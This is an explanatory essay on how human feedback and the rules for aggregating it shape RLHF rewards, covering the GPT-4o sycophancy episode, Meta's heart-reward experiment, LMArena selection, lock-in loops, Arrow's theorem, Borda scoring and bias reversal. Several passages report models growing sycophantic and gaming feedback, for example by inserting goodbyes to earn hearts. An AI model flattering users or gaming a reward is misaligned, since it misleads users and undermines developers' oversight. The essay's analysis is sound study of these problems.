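OpenAI blamed short-term feedback for the GPT-4o episode. That fits the explanation that users approved of responses only in the moment better than the explanation that the users who gave feedback were unusual. The user trial offers some support for the first explanation, because patterns of use come from everyone in a trial, not only from people who click to give feedback. But OpenAI did not release the trial's figures, and the people who soon complained about the update may not have been those who had liked it.

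*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found similar evidence in real conversations. It looked for exchanges with "disempowerment potential", in which an assistant might distort a person's beliefs or values, or lead her to act against them. Users gave these exchanges a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. This might also reflect an unusual sample, since people who bring personal troubles to a chatbot could be more generous with praise in general.

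Meta's work on hearts is better evidence of what user feedback does to a model. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model, differing only in the weight given to a reward that predicted whether a user would give an answer a heart, and randomly assigned users to the versions. They trained the reward using every answer without a heart as a negative example, although many users had probably never thought of giving one.

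| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the 28 per cent rise amounts to 28 more per 100,000 answers. The smaller rise may be due to chance, since the analysis treated prompts as independent even though one user can send many. The changes in the model are clearer. Its answers became more cheerful and contained about half as many follow-up questions, and at the highest weight they sometimes included a goodbye when the user wasn't ending the conversation. Its helpfulness score, from a reward trained on paid raters' choices, fell by 4 per cent at the lower weight and 16 per cent at the higher.

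The model's goodbyes came partly from the timing of the feedback, since users tended to give hearts at the end of a chat. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned this association and also said goodbye in the middle of conversations, where few users would have wanted it. Its cheerfulness seems more like a preference that users shared, although hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

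*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward and then to a more sycophantic policy. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary of the mathematics, to a first approximation, training makes the policy more agreeable if the base model's answers that agree with the user score higher on average than its other answers, and less agreeable if they score lower. On OpenAI's account, the primary signal may have kept the difference in average scores small or negative until the update.

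### Who benefits from public votes?

Arena's voters can also influence a model that never trains on their votes, if its developer tests several versions on the site and releases the one voters like best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million comparisons and found that some companies did this far more than others. Meta had 27 private versions on the main site in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found none from academic laboratories.

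Companies also received unequal amounts of data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, and on some days a single model from either company appeared in up to 34 per cent of comparisons. The highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3 per cent. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

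Arena disputed much of this. It pointed out that a language model, not people, judges that test, and said that any company may submit as many versions as the site can handle. It also said that open models had received 40.9 per cent of the data, not 8.8. These percentages differ mostly because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from models with only their weights public. Their figures for the two groups add up to 38.6 per cent.

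The two sides also disagree about how much a company gains by choosing its best private score. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent results from their simulation, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and 50 points for twenty in another. Arena says the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069 with margins of error of about 20 points. By a rough calculation, errors of that size would make the best of 27 identical copies score about 20 points too high by luck, which is between the two sides' estimates.

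New votes remove the luck, but not the effect of choosing between versions that really differ. Arena approves of this selection because it helps companies find their best models. The selection also gives Arena's voters influence over products used by people who have never heard of the site. Arena said that the model Meta entered under the Llama 4 name was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

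Several members of Singh's team work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. LMArena has since changed its rules. Its September 2025 policy allows all providers to test several versions, and labels a score preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Higher-scoring models still appear more often, and companies that test unreleased models still receive the conversations.

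### Does the model shape the feedback it later learns from?

If a chatbot changes what its users think, their later feedback will partly reflect what the chatbot told them. A developer who treats that feedback as independent evidence would then be training the chatbot partly on its own earlier answers.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a loop could entrench a mistake. In a simple case, each person in a group has a rough estimate of some quantity, and a model learns from all of them and tells everyone its combined estimate. Each person treats this as new evidence, although it already includes their own estimate, and so becomes overconfident. The model then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

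In their mathematical version, the outcome depends on

n × λ₁ × λ₂

where n is the number of users, λ₁ is how far the model trusts each user, and λ₂ is how far each user trusts the model. A trust of 1 means treating the other's opinion as equal to one's own. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above 1, the group becomes confident of something false. For 100 users, the loop becomes dangerous as soon as both kinds of trust exceed 0.1.

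That seems alarmingly low, but trust may not stay the same in larger groups. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may give each opinion less weight as the group grows, and that fact-checking and sources other than users can pull the model back towards the truth. A user who realised the model was partly repeating her own opinion could also discount its answer.

They then simulated the loop with 100 artificial people who consulted an artificial expert on topics from a Reddit debating forum. Opinions on all four topics converged towards one extreme. But the same small language model played both the people and the expert, so its biases might have produced some of the convergence. A comparison with an expert that never learned from the group would have helped to separate the loop's effect from the model's biases.

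Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a record of 167,062 people's conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

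This is weak evidence for a loop. Updates may have changed who used the site or what they used it for, and the study doesn't show that the new versions had learned from opinions the old ones had shaped. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Findings about recommender systems, which social media sites use to choose what people see, are mixed.

Developers could test whether flattering models make users prefer flattery, and whether their feedback then makes models more flattering. They could randomly give some users a more flattering model for a few months, then ask everyone to judge the same pairs of answers from other models. If this loop exists, people who had used the flattering model should choose flattering answers more often than the others, and a reward trained on their choices should score flattery higher. They might instead have grown tired of flattery, in which case their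 feedback would make models less flattering.

### Power, profit or short-sightedness?

Short-sighted judgment explains the taste for flattery better than power relations do. Training on participants' ratings also made a model more flattering in the follow-up to PRISM, a research project rather than a commercial product. Nor does flattery clearly favour one social group over another. If ChatGPT's users owned it together and trained it on their own clicks, it would probably flatter them just as much.

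Commercial incentives partly explain why companies use this feedback. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with users staying, and OpenAI launched its update because people in the trial liked it. But wanting to keep customers would also explain why OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the profit motive alone doesn't predict how long a company will keep a flattering model.

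Power is more relevant to who decides how feedback is used. OpenAI alone decided how much weight to give users' thumbs-up clicks, and the button gives users no way to object to how their clicks are used. If users come to want what the model offers, a critical theorist might call these adaptive preferences, but there is still little evidence that this happens.

Arena is a clearer case of unequal power, but the inequality Singh and colleagues describe is between companies. It affects which companies can fit their models to the voters' tastes and has little effect on the tastes themselves. Equal access would be fairer to smaller developers, but it might also spread any bias among Arena's voters to more models.

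## How does combining many judgments decide whose views count?

Even if every company had equal access to Arena's votes, each would still need a rule for turning conflicting choices into one score per answer. The same is true of ratings from paid workers, even with a perfectly representative panel and a fair selection of answers. Different rules favour different people. Social choice theory, the study of such rules, developed around elections and economic policy, but much of its mathematics also applies to rewards.

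### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet described the field's basic puzzle in 1785. One person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the group picks, two of the three people would prefer a different one.

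In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better. In the modern version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), a procedure should meet five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have (unrestricted domain).
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never a cycle (social ordering).
- If everybody prefers x to y, the group's ranking puts x above y (weak Pareto).
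- No single person's preferences always prevail (non-dictatorship).
- The group's ordering of x and y depends only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of other options (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure meets all five.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a fair reward. A reward always yields a ranking, because numbers can't form a cycle. In the idealised case discussed below, Bradley–Terry training can also handle any set of rankings, respects unanimity and has no dictator, so by the theorem it must violate independence. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes weakening independence as the general way to avoid Arrow's result when combining rankings. This isn't obviously a serious loss, since people's opinion of a third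 option can be a clue to how strongly they feel about the other two.

Arrow also allowed only rankings as evidence, because he doubted that anyone could meaningfully compare the strength of one person's preference with another's. Developers can ask for more than rankings, as PRISM did with its sliding scale. A policy can also vary its answers instead of always giving the winning one. Most importantly, the theorem takes the voters and the options as given, whereas much of the dispute about RLHF concerns who chooses them.

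### Choices that a developer can't hand over

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that society has no single view for an AI system to follow until someone has decided whose views to include (standing), how to measure them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). He was responding to some writers' proposal that AI systems follow society's views so that designers need not impose their own.

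In practice, whoever hires the raters decides whose views count, but the question also covers people who can't be hired. Baum points out that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and that future generations can't express a view at all. The procedure also can't decide who takes part, because someone has to set it up first. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

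Measurement matters because people's views depend on how one asks. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from a questionnaire would save energy, and one could argue that either car follows her real values. A chatbot's developer faces much the same choice between learning from a user's immediate thumbs-up and learning from her opinion a month later.

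Conitzer and colleagues give a neat example of how much aggregation can matter. In it, 23 voters rank three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

If a first place earns two points and a second place one, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. If the option with the fewest first places drops out and its voters' next choices count instead, A wins. B wins under ranked pairs, a third method that resolves a cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority. The same votes can therefore make any of the three options win, depending on which reasonable rule is used.

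Baum concludes that designers can't escape ethical decisions by deferring to society. Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik (2025) similarly argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views only moves the moral commitments elsewhere, often where they are hard to see. But an unavoidable choice can still be good or bad, and people can criticize a rule if it is published. Most developers use the rule built into the Bradley–Terry loss, where few people would think to look for it.

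### Why Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda score

An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random rival. The score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the voting method behind it in the eighteenth century. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

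The result assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Let p(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer answer a to answer b. Training then chooses the scores r that minimise

L = − Σ p(a, b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b))

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers. The proof takes three steps.

1. Change one score, r(a), slightly and leave the rest alone. The loss changes at a rate of Σ [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b)], summed over a's rivals b. Each term is the predicted chance that a beats b minus the actual share of raters who prefer it.
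2. At the minimum this rate is zero, so the predicted chances add up to the same total as the actual shares. Dividing both totals by the number of rivals shows that a's average predicted win rate equals its Borda score.
3. Suppose a scores higher than another answer, a′. Then a has the better predicted chance against every third answer, and the predicted chance that a beats a′ is above one half. Its average predicted win rate is therefore higher, and by step 2 so is its Borda score. If the two rewards are equal, the same reasoning makes the Borda scores equal.

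The reward therefore gets each answer's average right, but it can get individual pairs wrong.

### One panel, two winners

Suppose a prompt has a blunt answer A, a tactful answer B and an evasive answer C. Of 100 raters, 55 rank them A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
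| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 |

The reward model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. Its fitted rewards put B about 0.53 above A and C about 0.99 below A, so the model predicts that 63 per cent of raters would choose B over A, but only 45 per cent would. If the base model gives the three answers equally often and β is 5, the policy gives B 93 per cent of the time.

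Now suppose several raters judge each pair and the developer records only the majority's choice, as Halpern and colleagues say many prominent projects do. A beats both B and C, so A wins. Social choice theorists call this the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In this example, storing one label per pair instead of all the votes changes the winner.

Neither result is a mistake. The Borda score favours B because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 raters rank A below even the evasive answer. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broadly acceptable answers, and mention the standard complaint that it rewards blandness. The Copeland rule picks A, which is the first choice of 55 raters and the last choice of 45.

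Changing the panel may make less difference than changing the rule. If a share s of raters belongs to the first group, A's Borda score is s and B's is 1 − s/2, so A wins only when s exceeds two thirds. The ranking stays B, A, C for any share between one third and two thirds. If the first group makes up 55 per cent of the public, a developer could recruit 40 or 65 per cent of its raters from that group and get the same ranking as with a perfectly representative sample.

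The scores would still change. At 65 per cent, B would lead A by only about 0.08, and at β = 5 the policy would give B 60 per cent of the time instead of 93. An auditor who looked only at the ranking would miss that the reward has inherited the panel's extra preference for bluntness.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 55 falsely ranked the tactful answer last, reporting A, C, B, the Borda scores would be 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport this way. A paid worker who sees one pair at a time and doesn't know how others will vote would find this very hard, but an organised group of users on a public site might manage it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a defence by Kleine Buening and colleagues, which takes a median of fitted models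 so that dishonest raters have little to gain.

### Near-copies of an answer

B wins because it always beats C. If the candidates include many versions of A that differ only in wording, C accounts for a smaller share of B's comparisons, and most are with versions of A, which B loses to.

Suppose there are n versions of A, and raters split evenly when comparing one with another. Each version has n + 1 rivals, and so does B. The Borda scores are

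- for each version of A: (0.5(n − 1) + 1.1) / (n + 1)
- for B: (0.45n + 1) / (n + 1)

With eight versions, A and B tie. With more than eight, every version of A ranks above B, although the raters and their opinions are the same. This violates Arrow's independence condition, because the ranking of A and B changed with the list of other options.

Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's sampled answers cluster around a few typical responses, so a candidate set may contain many paraphrases of one response and a single example of another. Even with a fair sample of raters, the reward can therefore be skewed towards the answers the model produces most often.

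Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that Procaccia and colleagues proposed in 2025. It weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Nine paraphrases of an answer then share roughly the weight that one would have had. The drawback is that someone must define when two answers are close. A measure based on vocabulary might treat "see a doctor" and "don't see a doctor" as near-copies, even though the raters would care only about the difference.

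### Ranking against a unanimous panel

Social choice theorists often judge a rule by axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should arguably meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tested reward learning against two of them. Pareto optimality requires that an answer every rater prefers to another get the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the reward reproduce that ranking.

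The vote on the blunt answer already violates majority consistency, since the majority's ranking is A, B, C and the reward's is B, A, C. Bradley–Terry training does satisfy Pareto optimality when each answer's score can be set independently. But real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so that they can score answers nobody has rated. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They proved that Bradley–Terry training then fails both axioms, as does training with a wide range of similar loss functions.

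Their counterexample is easier to follow with invented labels. Suppose answers differ in formality and detail. Sixty per cent of raters like both equally, while the rest dislike formality and don't care about detail. Three answers have formality levels of 2, 1 and 0, and detail levels of 1, 1 and 0. The larger group ranks them in that order and the smaller group in reverse, so every pair splits 60–40. The scores that best fit these splits are evenly spaced. The formality levels are evenly spaced too, so the reward puts all its weight on formality and none on detail.

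Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each answer, which hardly changes the fit. For example, the copy of the third answer could be 0.01 less formal and 0.02 more detailed than the original. Both groups would prefer this copy, the larger because it gains more detail than it loses formality, and the smaller because it is less formal. But the reward rises with formality and does not depend on detail, so the copy would score lower. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the original proof, but say that a correction restores the result.

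In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure by treating the size of the reward model's weights as a limited budget. Where raters disagree, large differences in reward increase the training loss whichever answer they favor, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Training uses the budget on the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences between answers, and a tiny improvement that everyone likes may get no weight.

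Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models can still violate Pareto optimality. This can happen when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more and limits on the size of its weights. But they fix the model's size before constructing the counterexample, and a larger model might get that example right. Their theorems therefore rule out a guarantee but don't show how often large reward models contradict a unanimous panel. Unanimity is also rare among many raters. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. A violation could then mean that an answer gets a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

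Researchers have found several ways to restore the axioms, each with its own cost:

- Ge and colleagues replace the loss with a version of the Copeland rule. It fills the ranking from the top, and admits an answer only if a linear reward could put it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This satisfies both axioms, provided that a linear reward can represent each rater's own ranking.
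- Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data. Linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers evenly and all the differences are equally large. Majority consistency can still fail, and no real dataset is so regular, though developers could move towards it by choosing or reweighting pairs.
- Nasipuri and colleagues let each answer's score depart from the linear formula, and keep the total departure as small as possible. This satisfies both axioms whatever the raters think, but only for answers in the data, since a new answer has no correction of its own.

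Nasipuri and colleagues developed a variant for use on new answers that keeps only the linear part and is trained to make fewer violations. On a real dataset of deliberation with individual raters' judgments, it made 16.12 per cent fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry reward, which is a modest gain. The count combines violations of unanimous and majority preferences, so we can't tell from it how many went against every rater.

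### What comparisons leave out

A reward can satisfy both axioms and still harm a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American school pupils apply to college. The developer asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority benefits slightly, but poorer students may not find out how to pay for college.

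Suppose 80 per cent of users lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 per cent gain ten. The average gain is 1.2 points, but the comparisons go 80–20 against mentioning the grant, so the learned reward for mentioning it is about 1.4 lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues partly attribute this to the customer base, but a representative sample would help only if poorer students made up most of it. A pairwise choice records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Averaging numerical ratings would in principle capture the difference, if people used the scale in the same way.

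Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a judgment but isn't available to the reward model, such as a student's income. A rater's mood and the instructions she followed can also be hidden context. In every case, training combines the judgments by Borda score without recording the contexts they came from.

Choices carry some information about how strong a preference is, because people choose less consistently when they care less. In the standard mathematical model, a rater who values A more than B by d, on a scale from 0 to 1, chooses A with probability σ(ηd), where η measures how closely choices follow values. At η = 10, someone with a preference of 0.2 picks their favourite 88 per cent of the time, and someone with the strongest possible preference does so almost always. The second preference is five times as strong but has little more effect on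 the data.

If 80 per cent of people prefer A by 0.2 and 20 per cent prefer B by 1, A wins about 70 per cent of comparisons, although B is slightly better on average. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.087 would produce the same result, even though A is better for them. No analysis of the pooled comparisons could tell these populations apart.

Social choice theorists measure the resulting loss as distortion, which is the highest average benefit any policy could achieve divided by the chosen policy's average benefit, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report results from Gölz and colleagues (2025) for large η and one comparison per rater. No method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Bradley–Terry training without a penalty for leaving the base model has a worst-case distortion of at least about η, which may grow as fast as η². At η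 = 20, the best method might deliver only a tenth of the achievable benefit, and Bradley–Terry training a twentieth or less. We can infer little from these worst cases about the loss on ordinary prompts.

These limits depend on each rater making only one comparison. A second comparison can help distinguish indifferent raters from firmly opposed camps, because it shows which choices go together. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater and their proportions. Raters in PRISM made far more than two. With datasets like this, a developer only needs to record who made each choice to keep that information.

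### Other rules, and what they do for a minority

In the earlier example, 55 raters rank the blunt (A), tactful (B) and evasive (C) answers in the order A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. We assume that A, B and C give the first group benefits of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the second group benefits of 0, 1 and 0.5. The table shows each group's average benefit if the policy follows each rule fully, ignoring the base model's influence.

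| Rule | Answers given | The 55 | The 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | Always B | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Majority label for each pair | Always A | 1.00 | 0 |
| Distributional reward, avoiding contested answers | Always B | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Max-min between the groups | A 29%, B 71% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Maximal lottery | Always A | 1.00 | 0 |
| Follow a rater drawn by lot | A 55%, B 45% | 0.82 | 0.45 |

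Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed the distributional reward, which estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that something hidden, such as who the raters were, affects the judgments. They tested the method on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and it detected where these aims conflicted. When they also penalised answers with a wide range, the reward was much less likely to favour answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful.

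Avoiding contested answers gives a minority some protection from answers it hates. But an answer that only a minority wants is also contested, so the method might suppress it. And because the method still learns from comparisons, in the Pell Grant case it could detect that a fifth of users disagree with the rest, but not that the grant matters ten times as much to them.

A max-min objective makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* lists MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, among the proposals for people with diverse preferences. Group size doesn't affect this objective, so the policy in the table would be the same if the second group had 5 members instead of 45. This works well if the five are poorer students who need to know about a grant, but much less well if they want the chatbot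 to insult everyone else.

The developer also has to identify the groups and compare their benefits on one scale, a comparison Arrow thought meaningless. Baum's discussion of gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party, also applies here. Dividing raters by income would protect poorer users, but they might be a minority within every group if raters were divided by religion.

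Maximal lotteries address Condorcet's cycles by assigning a probability to each answer. A lottery is maximal if no other answer or mixture of answers would beat it on average in a majority vote. In Condorcet's example, the maximal lottery gives A, B and C a third each. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that a single score per answer can't represent such a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback therefore uses no such score and trains the policy to do well in comparisons against rival policies.

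Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion. In the table, however, its lottery always picks A, which has an average benefit of 0.55 across all raters, compared with 0.78 for B. Distortion measures a rule's worst case, so a rule with the lowest distortion can still do poorly in a particular case. When one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks it, so the randomness doesn't help a minority of 45 per cent. Adding near-copies of an answer can also affect a maximal lottery, although adding exact copies doesn't.

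Picking a rater at random and following her ranking gives each group influence in proportion to its size. Raters also have no reason to lie, since a rater's answer matters only if she is picked. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses this procedure as its main example of a method that raters can't manipulate. But a user receives whatever answer the chosen rater prefers. Proportional variety may suit requests for poems, but if one rater in twenty holds a dangerous belief about medicine, one patient in twenty would hear it.

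Developers could avoid much of the problem by adapting the policy to each user, so that people who like blunt answers get them. Halpern and colleagues warn that this may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Personalization also gives no say to people other than the user who are affected by an answer, such as an employee whose manager asks a chatbot how to refuse her a pay rise.

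## When does training on biased judgments give a biased reward, and when does it not?

Every rule for combining judgments uses whatever judgments people supply, including prejudiced ones, but training on them can reverse the prejudice. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) showed that, under some conditions, the more prejudiced the people who produced the data, the more a model trained on it favours the group they were prejudiced against. Critics of RLHF mostly assume that training preserves prejudice, an assumption often summed up as "bias in, bias out".

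### Prejudiced officers and a lenient model

Their main example is police officers who search pedestrians for contraband. An officer gains 1 by finding some and pays a cost c for every search. A prejudiced officer also gains τ from searching a Black pedestrian, whatever the result. The officer therefore searches when

expected guilt ≥ c − τR

Expected guilt is the officer's estimate of the chance that the person is carrying contraband, and R is 1 for a Black pedestrian and 0 for a white one. Officers base the estimate partly on recorded details, such as age and location, and partly on unrecorded ones, such as how nervous the person seems.

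A data scientist then trains a model to predict whether someone is carrying contraband, using race and the recorded details. She knows the answer only for people officers searched. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a group of Black pedestrians all have the same recorded details, but officers can tell from their behaviour that half are high-risk and half low-risk. Sixty per cent of the high-risk half carry contraband, as do 20 per cent of the low-risk half. If c is 0.5, unprejudiced officers search only the high-risk half. If τ is 0.35, the search threshold for Black pedestrians drops to 0.15 and officers search everyone in the group. The data scientist could train three different models on the results.

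| What the model predicts | Unprejudiced officers | Prejudiced officers |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people whom officers searched | 60% | 40% |
| The officers' decision to search | 50% | 100% |
| A successful search, counting everyone else as carrying nothing | 30% | 40% |

The true rate of contraband is 40 per cent. Unprejudiced officers' data overstate it because they searched people who behaved suspiciously, and the model has no data on that behaviour. Prejudiced officers search Black pedestrians less selectively, so their data give a rate closer to the true one. If white pedestrians have the same mix of risks, both kinds of officer search only the high-risk half of them, and the model predicts 60 per cent. A police force that searched everyone with a predicted chance of at least 50 per cent would then search all of these white pedestrians and none of the Black ones. If the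 officers had been unprejudiced, the force would have searched everyone.

So the model of outcomes reverses the officers' bias. The model of their decisions inherits it, and so does the third model, because it treats unsearched people as innocent and its labels therefore depend partly on whom the officers chose to search. Rambachan and Roth prove that these directions hold in general, although a small prejudice may have no effect. With τ at 0.2, for example, the bar would be 0.3 and officers would still not search the low-risk half.

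The result can hold even when prejudice produces less data about the disfavoured group. A manager who holds Black applicants to a higher standard hires fewer of them, but those he hires are exceptionally good. A model trained on employees' performance will then overestimate how well Black applicants in general would perform and recommend hiring more of them. By the same logic, a manager who holds a group to a lower standard to help it may cause the model to rate that group lower.

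### What the reversal depends on

The reversal depends on officers recording outcomes honestly. If the prejudiced officers falsely reported contraband in a third of their fruitless searches, the 40 per cent in the example would become 60 and the reversal would disappear. Rambachan and Roth assume that this kind of falsification doesn't happen, but acknowledge that it is a serious worry in many real settings.

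The officers must also act on relevant information that the model lacks. If nervous behaviour had no connection with contraband, searching calm people as well would not change the rate of finds. The reversal still occurs when officers make random errors in estimating risk, provided that the errors are unrelated to guilt and to the hidden behaviour, and that their distribution meets a technical condition. But it may not occur under other forms of prejudice, such as a stereotype that distorts an officer's estimate of the risk.

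Finally, the data scientist must train only on people officers searched, make no correction for how officers selected them, and let the model use race. If the law forbids using race, the effect can be in either direction, depending on how well the other details predict race.

Rambachan and Roth tested the idea on records of more than 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as the information hidden from the model, and discarded the results of selected searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias grew, the model of outcomes placed fewer Black people in the riskier half of the population, while the other two models placed more there. The effect can therefore arise with realistic data, but the simulated bias followed the rule in their theory, so the result isn't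 evidence about how the real prejudices of New York's officers would affect a model.

### Which kind of model is a reward model?

Rambachan and Roth don't discuss language models, so applying their result to rewards is an extrapolation. But an ordinary reward model clearly falls in the case where bias is inherited. It predicts which of two responses a rater will choose, and that choice is recorded for every pair the raters compared. It isn't trained on a later outcome, so the raters' prejudice can't affect which outcomes are in the data. If raters become more inclined to pick standard English over a dialect, the choices the model has to predict shift in the same direction.

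Training on checked outcomes may avoid raters' prejudices. If a program tests every piece of code that a model writes, raters don't decide which results go into the data, so their prejudices don't affect that part of the reward.

A learned reward can reverse people's bias only if those people control which answers get a result. Suppose a company's support staff choose which of a chatbot's draft replies to send, and a reward model learns to predict whether a reply solved the customer's problem. Among drafts in a certain dialect, half have a 90 per cent chance of solving the problem and half have a 50 per cent chance, and staff can tell which is which from the customer's file. If staff send all the drafts, the success rate in the data is 70 per cent. If they dislike the dialect and send only the better half, the rate is 90 per cent, and the reward for writing in the dialect goes up. But if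 the developer counts every unsent draft as a failure, the rate is 45 per cent, lower than if staff had sent every draft, and the reward inherits their dislike.

This example depends on the customer's file. A reward model reads the same prompt and answer as the person judging them, so there is usually less hidden information than on a street corner, and any reversal would probably be weaker.

Meta's experiment with hearts resembles the version in which unsent drafts count as failures, because the team treated every answer without a heart as a negative example. A reward trained that way predicts whether a user will both like an answer and give it a heart. It therefore inherits the habits of people who give hearts, even if everyone likes the same answers.

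Developers can't always base rewards on outcomes instead of judgments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses research tasks in which success is hard to define or check, and points out that human approval doesn't indicate correctness there. It is also hard to define or check whether an answer is condescending to a benefit claimant. In such cases the reward has to come from somebody's judgment, and how biased it is depends on how far the errors in different people's judgments cancel out.

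### What averaging removes

Suppose two answers differ in real quality by Δr and in some irrelevant feature, such as length, by Δf. Rater i prefers the first answer with probability

σ(Δr + b_i Δf)

where b_i is how strongly the feature sways that rater. A positive b_i means a taste for long answers, and a negative one a taste for short answers.

If the answers are equally good (Δr = 0) and the first is one unit longer (Δf = 1), the share p of choices favoring the longer answer is the average of σ(b_i) across raters. Bradley–Terry training turns this share into a reward difference of log(p / (1 − p)). An unbiased reward would have a difference of zero.

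| Raters | Choices for the longer answer | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| All have b = 1 | 73% | 1.00 |
| 70% have b = 1, 30% have b = −1 | 59% | 0.37 |
| Half have b = 1, half have b = −1 | 50% | 0 |

When all raters share a bias, the reward contains all of it. Opposing biases cancel completely only when they are evenly balanced. For example, if 70% of raters are biased toward a response and 30% are equally biased against it, the two groups might choose it with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. The average probability is then 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269, or about 0.592, and the reward keeps a little over a third of the majority's bias.

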